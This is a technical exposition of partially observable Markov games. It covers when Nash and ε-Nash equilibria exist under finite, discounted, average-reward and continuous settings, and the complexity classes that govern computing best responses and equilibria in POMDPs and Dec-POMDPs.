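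Some applied papers restrict both. Karthikeyan and Pant model racing and other continuous zero-sum games as POMGs, and define a policy as a map from the player's current observation to a distribution over actions. Their best responses and ε-Nash equilibria range over a set of "admissible" policies, so under this definition no player is tested against an opponent with memory. This is harmless if the current observation contains everything relevant, but may not be if the observation is a single occupancy grid, as in their example. Such a grid maps the cells that objects currently fill, so it shows where a rival car is but not how fast it is moving.

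The pursuit game has the same problem if the pursuer receives the signal, waits one step without observing anything new, and then searches. A pursuer with perfect recall still has the signal in its history, so the value remains 8/9. A pursuer that acts only on its current observation sees a blank when it searches. If only such pursuers are considered, $p = q = 1/3$ is again an exact equilibrium, but a pursuer that remembers one observation can again gain 0.4.

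## Does an equilibrium always exist?

Every finite POMG has a Nash equilibrium if it ends after a fixed number of steps or discounts future rewards. An equilibrium may not exist if players care about their long-run average reward, or if their observations range over a continuum. Some of these games do not even have an ε-Nash equilibrium for small ε.

### Finite games

A POMG always has an equilibrium if its sets of states, actions and observations are finite and it lasts $H$ steps. Each player then has finitely many histories, and so finitely many deterministic policies. A table can list the expected returns for every combination of these policies, as it did for the pursuit game. This turns the POMG into a one-shot game in which each player picks one deterministic policy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every one-shot game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium in mixed strategies.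 A mixed strategy in the one-shot game is a mixed policy in the POMG, and by Kuhn's theorem some behavioural policy has the same returns.

Nash's theorem can be proved with a fixed-point argument that maps each joint mixed policy to the set of all combinations of best responses to it. A joint policy that belongs to the set it is mapped to is a fixed point, and therefore an equilibrium. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists because three conditions hold. The set of mixed policies is convex and compact (every sequence has a subsequence converging to a member of the set). The best responses to any joint policy form a non-empty convex set. Returns are continuous, so a limit of best responses is a best response to the limit of the joint policies. The theorem doesn't provide a method for finding the fixed point, so computing an equilibrium is a separate problem from proving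 that one exists.

Perfect recall is needed only to convert mixed policies into behavioural ones. Suppose that, in the game of two matching presses from the previous section, the opponent loses whatever the player wins. A player who forgets the first press can guarantee only 1/4 with a behavioural policy. But the opponent cannot hold the player below 1/2, because however the opponent guesses, either "always left" or "always right" wins at least half the time. These two values would have to be equal in a zero-sum equilibrium, so the game has no equilibrium in behavioural policies, although it still has one in mixed policies.

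With an infinite horizon there are infinitely many deterministic policies, and Nash's theorem doesn't apply directly. Discounting solves this, because distant rewards hardly matter. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the rewards after step $T$ add up to at most

$$\frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

The players can use an equilibrium of the $T$-step game and act arbitrarily afterwards. If $T$ is large enough that play after step $T$ can change each player's discounted payoff by at most $\varepsilon$, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, so the result is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. For rewards in $[0,1]$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $T = 917$ is enough.

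An exact equilibrium follows by taking a limit. Let $\pi^T$ be the joint policy just described, which assigns a distribution over actions to each of countably many histories. The set of joint policies is compact, so some subsequence of $\pi^1, \pi^2, \dots$ converges at every history to a joint policy $\pi$. Returns are continuous under this convergence, since the return from the first $N$ steps depends on finitely many probabilities and the later steps contribute at most $\gamma^N/(1-\gamma)$. If some deviation from $\pi$ were profitable, the same deviation would gain almost as much against $\pi^T$ for large $T$ in the subsequence. But the most a player can gain by deviating from $\pi^T$ tends to zero as $T$ grows, so $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium.

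Both arguments still hold with infinitely many states, as long as the players have finitely many actions and observations. For example, the hidden state can be a point in space.

### Long-run average rewards

Some authors evaluate an infinite game by its long-run average reward,

$$\liminf_{N \to \infty} \frac{1}{N}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_{h=1}^{N} r_{i,h} \right].$$

This return isn't continuous in the sense used above. Two policies can agree for the first million steps and still have completely different averages.

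*Stochastic games with non-observable actions* (Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, 2003) gives a two-player game that has no equilibrium for this reason. At each step, player 1 continues or stops, and player 2 goes left or right. The table lists player 1's reward first, then player 2's. Once player 1 stops, each player's reward stays fixed forever.

| | Player 2 goes left | Player 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
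| Player 1 continues | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 stops | 1, 0 forever | −1, 1 forever |

Each player sees only their own actions and rewards. Player 1 earns 0 from continuing no matter what player 2 does, so player 1 learns nothing about player 2's choices until it is too late.

Suppose this game had an ε-Nash equilibrium with $\varepsilon < 1/8$. Player 2 could go right until player 1 has almost certainly stopped, if player 1 is ever going to stop, and then go left forever. This earns almost 1, so player 2 must earn at least $1 - \varepsilon$ in the equilibrium. The probability that player 1 stops while player 2 goes left is therefore at most ε, so player 1 earns at most ε. Player 1 can also guarantee 0 by never stopping, so the probability that player 1 stops while player 2 goes right is at most $2\varepsilon$. The game therefore probably continues forever, and player 2 can earn enough only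 by going left with probability at least $1 - 3\varepsilon$ at some step. If player 1 waited for that step and stopped, player 1 would earn at least $1 - 6\varepsilon$. This is more than $2\varepsilon$, so player 1 would gain more than ε, which contradicts the assumption.

If player 1 could see player 2's actions, the game would have an ε-Nash equilibrium for every $\varepsilon > 0$. Flesch and colleagues also construct a three-player game that has no ε-equilibrium for small ε, even though every player sees all players' rewards. With discounting, both games have exact equilibria, like any other finite POMG.

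Nobody knows whether long-run averages can cause the same failure in a finite game where all players see the state and each other's actions. The question concerns approximate equilibria, since a two-player game called the Big Match already has no exact one. Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, describe this as one of the main open problems in game theory. Vieille proved in 2000 that approximate equilibria exist for two players, but proofs for three or more players cover only special classes of games. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, still lists a closely related version of the problem as open. Simon (2023), in *A Stochastic Game without Approximate Equilibria*, announced that a four-player game called the Mousetrap has no approximate equilibria. But its payoffs depend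 on the whole course of play in a more general way than a long-run average does, so it would not settle the question.

### Continuous actions

Irving Glicksberg extended Nash's theorem to infinite action sets in 1952. He showed that a one-shot game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if every player's action set is compact and the payoffs are continuous in the joint action. Compact action sets make the set of probability distributions over actions compact, and continuous payoffs make expected payoffs continuous in those distributions, so the fixed-point argument still works.

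Both assumptions are necessary in general. Suppose two players each name a whole number, and whoever names the larger one wins 1 from the other. Against any mixed strategy, a large enough number wins almost every time. In an ε-equilibrium, each player's expected payoff would therefore be at least $1-\varepsilon$, which is impossible for $\varepsilon < 1$ because the payoffs sum to zero. The action set in this game isn't compact. If the players instead choose from the compact interval $[0,1]$, and the larger number wins except that 1 loses to everything below it, the payoffs are discontinuous and the same argument applies with numbers just below 1.

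Glicksberg's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in POMGs with finitely many states and observations if the action sets are compact and the rewards and transition probabilities are continuous in the actions. A deterministic policy only needs to specify an action for each sequence of observations, because the player can work out their own past actions from the policy. With a finite horizon, such a policy is a finite list of actions, so the set of these policies is compact and the returns are continuous. With discounting, the list is infinite, but the set is still compact and the returns are still continuous.

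### Continuous observations

Continuous observations cause more trouble, because a policy must then specify an action for each of uncountably many observations. The difficulty already appears in a Bayesian game, which has only one step. Let $p$ be the joint distribution of the state and the players' observations, with marginals $\mu, p_1, \dots, p_n$. Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber proved in 1985 that an equilibrium exists under three main conditions: the action sets are compact, the rewards are continuous in the actions, and $p$ has a density $f$ relative to the product of its marginals. The last condition, which they called absolute continuity of information, means that any event that would have probability zero if the state and all the observations were drawn independently from their marginals also has probability zero in the game.

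The proof represents a policy by the joint distribution of observation and action that it produces. Compact action sets make the set of these distributions compact. The density then allows the return to be written as

$$V_i(\pi) = \int r_i(s,a)\, f(s,o)\, \mu(ds) \prod_{j=1}^{n} p_j(do_j)\, \pi_j(da_j \mid o_j).$$

In this formula the observations look independent because the factor $f$ contains all of their correlation. If the rewards are also continuous, the return is continuous in the players' distributions, as the fixed-point argument requires. The same method works over many steps if the players have finitely many actions and the observation kernel has a density relative to a fixed product measure at every step.

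Noisy sensors usually satisfy the condition. For example, two robots that measure the same position with independent bell-curve errors have readings with a joint density. But the condition fails if two players see exactly the same continuous signal, as Kojevnikov and Song (2026) point out in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*. If both see the same number, drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, their observations are always equal, an event that would have probability zero if the observations were independent.

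Continuity can then fail too. Suppose the players earn 1 if their actions match, and both play the $n$th binary digit of $w$. They always match, so their return is 1 for every $n$. As $n$ grows, this digit changes faster with $w$, and each player's policy approaches a coin toss unrelated to $w$. Two players who toss independent coins match only half the time, so the return drops to 1/2 in the limit.

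That game still has equilibria, such as always playing 0, so the condition, though sufficient for existence, is not necessary. Existence can fail when players share part of their information in such a way that the best action at one observation depends on the actions at infinitely many others.

### A game with no measurable equilibrium

In 2003, Simon, in *Games of Incomplete Information, Ergodic Theory, and the Measurability of Equilibria*, constructed a one-step game with three players and no measurable equilibrium. Hellman (2014), in *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria*, needed only two players. Kojevnikov and Song write out a version of Hellman's game, which becomes a one-step POMG if a coin toss decides whose reward counts:

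1. Fair coin tosses generate an infinite sequence of digits $x_0 x_1 x_2 \dots$, each 0 or 1. Another toss makes one of the players active.
2. The active player observes the whole sequence. The other player observes $x_1 x_2 x_3 \dots$, the same sequence without its first digit. Neither knows who is active.
3. Both players choose 0 or 1, and only the active player earns a reward. If $x_0 = 0$, it is 3 for matching the other player and 2 otherwise. If $x_0 = 1$, it is 4 for matching, 7 for playing 1 against 0, and 6 for playing 0 against 1.

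A player who observes a sequence $z$ is active with probability 1/2, and the player's choice matters only when active. The other player then observes the successor of $z$, which is $z$ without its first digit. If the other player's action at the successor is certain, the best response at $z$ is to copy that action if $z$ begins with 0 and to do the opposite if $z$ begins with 1.

The players cannot avoid this rule by mixing. Let $q$ be the probability that the other player plays 0 at the successor. A player whose sequence begins with 0 is indifferent only if $q = 1/2$, and one whose sequence begins with 1 only if $q = 2/5$. So a player can mix at $z$ only if the other player mixes at the successor, and then only for one of the two possible first digits. The probability that player 1 mixes is therefore at most half the probability that player 2 mixes, and vice versa, so both probabilities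 are zero.

Almost everywhere, then, the action at $z$ copies or opposes the action at its successor, which copies or opposes the action at its own successor, and so on. Changing any single digit of $z$ therefore reverses the action at $z$. No measurable policy can behave like this. For any measurable policy, a prediction of the action based on enough of the initial digits is correct with probability above 3/4. Flipping the next digit leaves the prediction unchanged but reverses the action, so the prediction is then correct with probability below 1/4. But a fair coin sequence with one digit flipped is still a fair coin sequence, so the two probabilities should be equal.

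If policies don't have to be measurable, the game does have equilibria. We can use the axiom of choice to fix the action at one sequence in each family of linked sequences, and the copying rule then determines almost all the other actions. But the expected returns of such policies are undefined, so they don't solve the problem in any useful sense.

### Optimal at every observation, or on average

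The argument still holds for policies that are only nearly optimal, provided they are nearly optimal at every observation. For any $q$, at least one of the two first digits makes one action better by at least 1/14 in expected reward, so mixing is still rare. Hellman's game therefore has no measurable policies that are within a small ε of optimal at every observation. Simon and Tomkowicz (2018), in *A Bayesian Game without ε-equilibria*, call such policies a Bayesian ε-equilibrium. They contrast it with a Harsanyi ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε on average over all observations. The NE-gap measures the average gain, so an ε-Nash equilibrium is a Harsanyi ε-equilibrium.

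Hellman's game has no exact Nash equilibrium, but it has an ε-Nash equilibrium for every $\varepsilon > 0$. Suppose the players always play 0 if their sequence begins with ten ones, whatever the successor's action is. With any other sequence, they read ahead to the first run of ten ones and work backwards from there, copying or opposing at each digit. This policy is measurable, and it makes mistakes only at sequences that begin with ten ones, which have probability 1/1,024. A mistake lowers a player's payoff by at most 3, and only if the player is active, so the NE-gap is at most $1.5/1{,}024 \approx 0.0015$. Using longer runs makes the gap as small as desired. Simon's 2003 game also has approximate equilibria for every ε, according to a private communication that Hellman cites.

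Simon and Tomkowicz compare the rare observations at which players act badly to a firewall, and they designed a three-player game in which no firewall can work. The game has no measurable ε-equilibrium for $\varepsilon \le 1/1000$, even on average. Each observation has two independent successors instead of one. One player's best action depends on whether the sum of a digit and the actions at both successors is odd or even, and the other two players relay those actions.

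Suppose we predict the action from more and more of the digits. If the policy is measurable, the share of cases in which the less common action occurs must shrink to zero. Copying or opposing a single successor leaves this share unchanged, so small errors can add up and reduce it to zero, but a second successor lets it recover. If the less common action has a share of 1/3 at each successor, the sum of the two actions is odd with probability $2 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac49$ and even with probability 5/9, so the smaller share rises to 4/9. Simon and Tomkowicz show that in a 1/1000-equilibrium the errors are too small to cancel this increase, and the average share never falls below 1/3.

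This counterexample rules out a general existence theorem for ε-Nash equilibria in POMGs with continuous observations, even for a single step. It matters less in practice, because some rewards in the game are as high as 2,000 and the proof excludes only equilibria with errors below about one two-millionth of that. The counterexample also depends on infinitely precise observations. If the players saw only the first million digits, there would be finitely many possible observations and an equilibrium would exist.

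### Fully observed games with no stationary equilibrium

If every player sees the state, a finite discounted Markov game always has a stationary equilibrium, in which each player's action depends only on the current state, as Arlington Fink proved in 1964. This can fail when there is a continuum of states, such as the interval $[0,1]$. *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium* (Levy, 2013) gives an example with finitely many players and actions, deterministic transitions and perfect information that does not have even an approximate stationary equilibrium.

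The examples are related to the Bayesian ones. In a stationary equilibrium, the best action in one state depends on what the players will do in the next state, much as the action at a sequence depends on its successor. Hellman uses such a link between stationary and Bayesian equilibria to build the two-player game.

However, a game without a stationary equilibrium can still have a Nash equilibrium. Saldi, Arslan and Yüksel (2024), in *General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces*, note that equilibria in history-dependent policies exist under mild conditions. Memory helps because it lets players choose among several continuations based on what happened earlier, which a stationary policy cannot do. Levy's example therefore shows only that an equilibrium may not exist when players in a fully observed game are restricted to stationary policies.

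A stationary ε-equilibrium also exists for every $\varepsilon > 0$ if transitions are random enough that the next state has a probability density, and this density varies continuously with the joint action (Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2022, *On Approximate and Weak Correlated Equilibria in Constrained Discounted Stochastic Games*). Continuity here means that the total difference between the densities goes to zero as the joint actions converge. An exact stationary equilibrium may still not exist, as an example by Levy and Andrew McLennan shows.

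### Existence through finite models

Saldi and colleagues prove that approximate equilibria exist by constructing them from finite games. They choose finitely many grid points so that every state is within distance $\delta$ of one, and do the same for the actions. They then group the states by their nearest grid point and average the rewards and transition probabilities over each group. This gives a finite Markov game, which has an equilibrium. In the original game, each player follows this equilibrium as if the state were the nearest grid point. For any fixed initial state, the most a player can gain by deviating, even to a history-dependent policy, goes to zero as $\delta$ does. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it can't be used to determine how fine the grid must be.

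The proof assumes compact action sets, bounded continuous rewards, and setwise continuity of the transitions. Setwise continuity means that, for every measurable set $B$, the probability of landing in $B$ changes continuously with the state and the actions. Robot motion with Gaussian noise in the next position satisfies this condition. Deterministic motion generally does not, because a tiny change in the starting point can move the next state from outside $B$ to inside it. Levy's deterministic example is therefore consistent with the theorem. Zero-sum games and games with a common reward need only a weaker continuity condition, which continuous deterministic motion satisfies.

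The theorem also assumes that every player sees the state exactly. A single player who cannot see the state can use a belief about it instead, but players with different observations generally have no common belief to use. So the theorem does not directly apply to POMGs.

Kojevnikov and Song allow private observations, but only in games with one step. Their players may disagree about the probabilities. For example, two players may each believe that the other's signal follows a bell curve centred near their own, but assume different amounts of noise. No single joint distribution $p$ could produce both sets of beliefs. Kojevnikov and Song prove that an equilibrium exists if the action sets are compact, the payoffs are bounded and continuous in the actions, and some product distribution $\nu$ dominates every player's beliefs at every observation. The last condition means that any event with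 probability zero under $\nu$ also has probability zero in each player's beliefs.

The proof treats $\nu$ as the common distribution and multiplies the payoffs by densities to correct for the difference. The resulting game satisfies Milgrom and Weber's condition and has an equilibrium that is optimal at almost every observation. At the remaining observations, each player switches to a best response. The other players assign those observations probability zero, so the switch does not affect their incentives, and the final policies are optimal at every observation.

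The condition always holds if there are countably many observations, and it can hold for a continuum of noisy ones. It fails in the version of Hellman's game that Kojevnikov and Song analyse, where each player is certain of the other's exact observation. Which observation that is depends on the player's own, so there are uncountably many possibilities. The condition would require a single probability distribution to give each of them positive weight, which is impossible.

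## Why is computing an equilibrium hard even in finite games?

Every finite POMG with a fixed horizon has a Nash equilibrium, but Nash's theorem gives no efficient way to find it. Listing the deterministic policies and comparing their returns was enough to solve the pursuit game. This method works for any finite POMG in principle, but the list soon becomes too long to write down as the game grows. Complexity theory explains how much a better algorithm could improve on this.

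### How many policies are there?

Take a player with two actions and two observations. There are 2 histories at step 1, 8 at step 2 and 32 at step 3, so with $H = 3$ the player has 42 histories. A deterministic policy picks one of two actions at each history, which makes $2^{42}$ policies, or about 4.4 trillion. In general, player $i$ has

$$N_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} |O_i|^h \, |A_i|^{h-1}$$

histories and $|A_i|^{N_i}$ deterministic policies. The number of histories is exponential in $H$, so the number of policies is doubly exponential.

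Many of these policies produce the same play, because one action for each sequence of observations is enough to determine it. When $H = 3$, that leaves $2 + 4 + 8 = 14$ choices, and so $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ distinct policies. The number of distinct policies still grows doubly exponentially with $H$.

| $H$ | Histories | Deterministic policies | Observation sequences | Policies that differ in play |
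|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 6 | 64 |
| 3 | 42 | $4.4 \times 10^{12}$ | 14 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 170 | $1.5 \times 10^{51}$ | 30 | $1.1 \times 10^{9}$ |
| 5 | 682 | $2.0 \times 10^{205}$ | 62 | $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ |

For two such players and $H = 5$, even the shorter lists give a table of returns with about $2 \times 10^{37}$ entries. Enumerating all the histories takes exponential time, while enumerating all the policies takes doubly exponential time. According to Garrido-Merchán, this difference explains why the problem is so much harder with several decision-makers than with one.

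But a problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. An MDP with 100 states and two actions has $2^{100}$ rules that assign an action to each state, yet dynamic programming finds the best one quickly. To show that a problem has no such shortcut, researchers compare it with other problems.

### The complexity classes

A complexity class is a set of problems that need similar resources as the input grows. Here the input is the game, which consists of the tables for $\mu$, $P$, $Z$ and $r$, and the horizon $H$. A horizon of a million takes only seven digits to write, so a short input could describe a very long game. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) avoids this by requiring $H$ to be less than the number of states, and the finite-horizon results below assume a similar limit.

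- **P** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- **NP** contains the yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **EXP** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, meaning $2^{n^k}$ steps for an input of length $n$ and some constant $k$.
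- **NEXP** contains the yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in exponential time, so the proofs themselves may be exponentially long.
- **PPAD** contains search problems that always have a solution, because each of them reduces to finding the end of a path in a huge directed graph.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it efficiently, and complete if it also belongs to the class. To fit an optimisation problem into a class of yes/no problems, researchers ask whether some policy has a value of at least a given number $K$. Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering that question.

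The classes of yes/no problems form a chain, P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP. Mathematicians have proved that P differs from EXP, and therefore from NEXP. They believe that neighbouring classes in the chain also differ, but have not proved it for any pair.

### Finding and checking a best response

If the other players' policies stay fixed, player $i$ faces a POMDP, and solving it gives a best response to those policies. This is useful in card games. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis point out in *Best-response play in partially observable card games* that an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum payoff against any opponent, but may earn less against a particular opponent than a best response would.

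Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that solving an ordinary MDP is P-complete, while solving one with a partially observed state (a POMDP) is PSPACE-complete. Polynomial memory is enough because an algorithm can compute the value of a POMDP recursively. The value of a history is that of its best action, and the value of an action depends on the histories that can follow. The algorithm explores one branch at a time and reuses the memory for the next, so it stores at most $H$ levels of the recursion at once. It takes exponential time, but it never writes out the policy, which would take exponential space, as Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) point out in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*.

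Lusena and colleagues start their hardness proof from a game about logic. A player's choices and coin flips alternately set the variables of a formula to true or false, and the player wins if the formula comes out true. Deciding whether the player can win with probability above 1/2 is PSPACE-complete.

Storing all the variables would take exponentially many states, so turning this game into a POMDP requires checking the formula without storing them all. Lusena and colleagues show how to do this in a related proof. The formula is a list of clauses, all of which must be true. The POMDP picks one clause at random, and its state records only whether that clause has come true yet. Because the player does not know which clause was picked, the player has to try to satisfy them all.

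One random check might miss a violation, so the POMDP repeats the game many times and pays a reward only if every check succeeds. Suppose there are 20 clauses and the player violates at least one in every game. The player then passes a single check with probability at most 0.95, and 400 checks in a row with probability at most about one in a billion. A theorem by Adi Shamir allows the proof to start from formulas that the player can satisfy either almost always or almost never. The best possible return is then either close to 1 or close to 0, and deciding which is PSPACE-hard.

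Approximation does not help in general. Lusena and colleagues show that, for any fixed $\varepsilon < 1$, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value unless P = PSPACE.

Checking an equilibrium is hard for the same reason. Suppose this POMDP also lets the player quit at the start, ending the game with a reward of 0. Since there is only one player, the NE-gap of the policy "quit" is the best return from playing on, which is either close to 0 or close to 1. If an algorithm could tell these two cases apart in polynomial time, then P = PSPACE. If quitting gave a reward of 1/2 instead, the first move in any ε-Nash equilibrium with small ε would show which case holds, so finding an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard too.

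This result applies to policies with short descriptions, such as "quit" or a small computer program. If the players' policies are instead tables with a row for every history, the input itself is exponentially long. For a fixed number of players, backward induction then computes the NE-gap in time polynomial in the length of those tables.

The check remains hard even if we consider only simple deviations. Finding the best memoryless policy, which looks only at the current observation, is NP-complete. In the proof, each observation identifies a variable but not the clause being tested. A memoryless player must therefore give the same answer every time a variable comes up, and can collect the reward only if those answers satisfy the whole formula. Lusena and colleagues also show that finding a memoryless policy that does at least as well as the average one is just as hard. Mundhenk (2000) proved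 in *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* that if a policy may use memory but must have a short description, the problem is complete for NP<sup>PP</sup>, a class between NP and PSPACE.

With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP and every number $K$, whether some policy earns more than $K$, even with discounting. Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, credits this result to Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon. But a discounted game still has a computable ε-best response, because a player can ignore everything after some step $T$, as in the existence proof. For long-run average rewards, even the approximate problem is undecidable, as Garrido-Merchán notes.

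### Beliefs that depend on the other players' policies

To compute a best response, a player treats the opponents' policies as fixed. In an equilibrium, every policy must be a best response to the others, which adds a difficulty when the state is hidden.

When every player sees the state, backward induction splits the problem into one-shot games, one for each state at each step. The players solve the games at the last step first, then use the values of those games to solve the step before. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, note that finding an equilibrium of a finite-horizon Markov game is therefore no harder than finding one in a one-shot game, up to a polynomial factor.

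Backward induction fails in the pursuit game because the state is hidden. It would start with the pursuer's search at step 2, but the best place to search depends on the evader's policy at step 1. At the equilibrium, the pursuer's belief in L after the signal $\ell$ is 1/3, which leaves the pursuer indifferent between the two places. If the evader instead picks L and R with equal probability, that belief is 0.8, and L is the better place to search. The evader's best choice at step 1 depends in turn on how the pursuer will search at step 2, so neither step can be solved before the other.

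A POMDP avoids this circle because the player knows every action that affected the state. In a POMG, player $i$ needs a belief $b(s, \tau_{-i})$ about both the state and the other players' histories. After choosing $a_i$ and observing $o_i'$, the player updates it to

$$b'\bigl(s', (\tau_{-i}, a_{-i}, o'_{-i})\bigr) \propto \sum_{s} b(s, \tau_{-i}) \, \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid \tau_{-i}) \, P(s' \mid s, a) \, Z(o' \mid s'),$$

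where ∝ means "equal up to a factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1". The factor $\pi_{-i}$ is the source of the trouble, since it is part of what the players are trying to compute. The belief is also very large. With two actions and two observations, a single opponent has 524,288 possible histories at step 10, each of which can go with any state. Shared rewards don't remove the problem: *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* notes that the single estimate of the state that summarises a POMDP player's history is not generally available in a Dec-POMDP.

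Guessing policies and improving them in turn does not always lead to an equilibrium. In the pursuit game, this process never ends because the only equilibrium requires both players to randomise. The evader keeps switching to the place the pursuer is not searching, and the pursuer keeps switching to follow.

A weaker form of backward induction still works. The 2004 planning algorithm by Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein starts at the last step and works backwards, building a set of policies for the remaining steps. It discards a policy only if the player could do at least as well without it under every belief about the state and the other players' remaining policies. If it can discard nothing, a set of $k$ policies becomes $|A_i| \, k^{|O_i|}$ policies one step earlier. With two actions and two observations, the set grows from 2 policies at the last step to 8, 128, 32,768 and then more than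 2 billion.

### The best joint policy for a team

Having several players makes the problem harder, and how much harder depends on their rewards. In a Dec-POMDP, all players receive the same reward, and the natural goal is to find the joint policy with the highest return. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved that deciding whether some joint policy has a return of at least $K$ is NEXP-complete, even for two players.

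The problem belongs to NEXP because a table of the joint policy can serve as the proof of a "yes" answer. The table is exponentially long, and an algorithm can compute the policy's expected return in exponential time.

The proof that the problem is NEXP-hard uses a tiling puzzle. It gives an $n \times n$ grid, a set of tile types, and rules for which types may be horizontal or vertical neighbors. The top left tile must be of type 0. Deciding whether a valid tiling of the whole grid exists is NEXP-complete because the input gives $n$ as digits instead of listing every square. With $n = 2^{20}$, a few lines of text describe a grid with about a trillion squares.

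Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman give the simplest version of the reduction in an earlier paper with the same title. It turns the puzzle into a game for two players:

1. The game picks two squares at random and reveals the first to player 1 and the second to player 2, one binary digit at a time. For $n = 2^{20}$ this takes 80 steps.
2. Each player names a tile type for their own square.
3. If the squares are the same, the tiles must match. If one square is directly to the right of the other, or directly below it, the tiles must obey the rules. If player 1 has the top left square, that player must name type 0.
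4. Both players get 0 if the answers pass these tests and −1 if they fail.

The state records only how the two squares are related, because storing the squares themselves would take about $n^4$ states. A small machine can work out this relation from the digits as they appear. For example, 3 and 4 are 011 and 100 in binary. Reading from the right, the digit pairs are (1,0), (1,0) and (0,1), which is the pattern of adding one and carrying. The machine only has to store whether the carrying has finished.

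A player's policy assigns a tile to every square, so it describes a complete tiling. If a valid tiling exists, both players can use it and always earn 0. Conversely, if they always earn 0, their two tilings must be identical and obey every rule. The players can therefore achieve an expected reward of 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

The private information is essential because a single player who saw both squares could pick an allowed pair of tiles for each pair of squares without having a valid tiling in mind. The two players cannot do this, because neither knows which square the other sees. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues extend the result to games in which the players could work out the state by pooling their observations.

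We can conclude little about approximation from the tiling proof, because the players notice a single error in a tiling only when the game picks exactly the two squares involved, which for $n = 2^{20}$ happens about once in $10^{24}$ plays. Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003), in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, instead modelled the players as provers who answer a verifier's questions and cannot talk to one another. They found complexity bounds on coordination that hold even if an approximate solution is enough.

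### Finding some equilibrium of a team game

Finding the best joint policy in a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-hard. That policy is a Nash equilibrium, but this doesn't imply that finding any equilibrium at all is NEXP-hard, because other equilibria may be much easier to find.

The tiling game has many Nash equilibria. Suppose both players use the same tiling, and it breaks the rules at exactly one pair of neighbouring squares. Player 1 could fix the error by changing the tile on one of those squares, but the players would then fail whenever the game gave both of them that square, because their tiles would differ. The game gives both players that square with probability $1/n^4$, the same probability with which it gives player 1 that square and player 2 the neighbouring one. Player 1 therefore gains nothing by changing the tile, and the same is true for player 2. The flawed tiling is an exact Nash equilibrium,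 even if a perfect tiling exists.

There is also a general method for finding an ε-Nash equilibrium of any Dec-POMDP. It starts with any joint policy. As long as some player can gain more than ε by changing policy, that player switches to a best response. Each switch raises everyone's return by more than ε. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed $H$, so the process stops after at most $H/\varepsilon$ switches, which is 1,000 when $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Each best response takes exponential time to compute, so the whole method does too, though finding the best joint policy probably takes even longer.

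In one-shot games, too, finding a good equilibrium can be harder than finding any equilibrium. In *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) turn a logical formula into a two-player game that always has an equilibrium in which both players get 0. An equilibrium in which each gets 1 exists only if the formula can be made true. Finding an equilibrium of such a game is trivial, but deciding whether the better one exists is NP-hard. They also show that deciding whether a Markov game has an equilibrium in deterministic policies is PSPACE-hard, even if the players never observe the state.

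### Opposed players and opposed teams

Finding an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum POMG with perfect recall takes at most exponential time. The game tree is exponentially large, and a linear program can solve it in time polynomial in its size. For the players in the table above with $H = 5$, the program uses 682 histories per player instead of $2 \times 10^{37}$ pairs of policies. No polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = PSPACE, because a POMDP is the special case in which the second player has no real choices.

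A partner makes the problem harder than an opponent does because a team of two lacks perfect recall. The team is like one player who sees the first member's observations, forgets them, and then sees the second member's. Garrido-Merchán reports that deciding whether a player without perfect recall can guarantee a given payoff in a game tree is NP-hard. This hardness is relative to the size of the tree, which can already be exponentially larger than the POMG.

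Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) study this connection between memory and complexity more generally in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*. They start from an older result, that two-person games with perfect information and polynomially many moves correspond to PSPACE, and ask which classes correspond to games with imperfect information or imperfect recall.

The problem is harder when two teams compete than when there is only one team. In *Competition adds complexity*, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2007) prove that deciding whether the first team has a joint policy that gives each of its members a positive expected reward, whatever the second team does, is complete for NEXP<sup>NP</sup>. This is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time by an algorithm that can get the answer to any NP question in one step.

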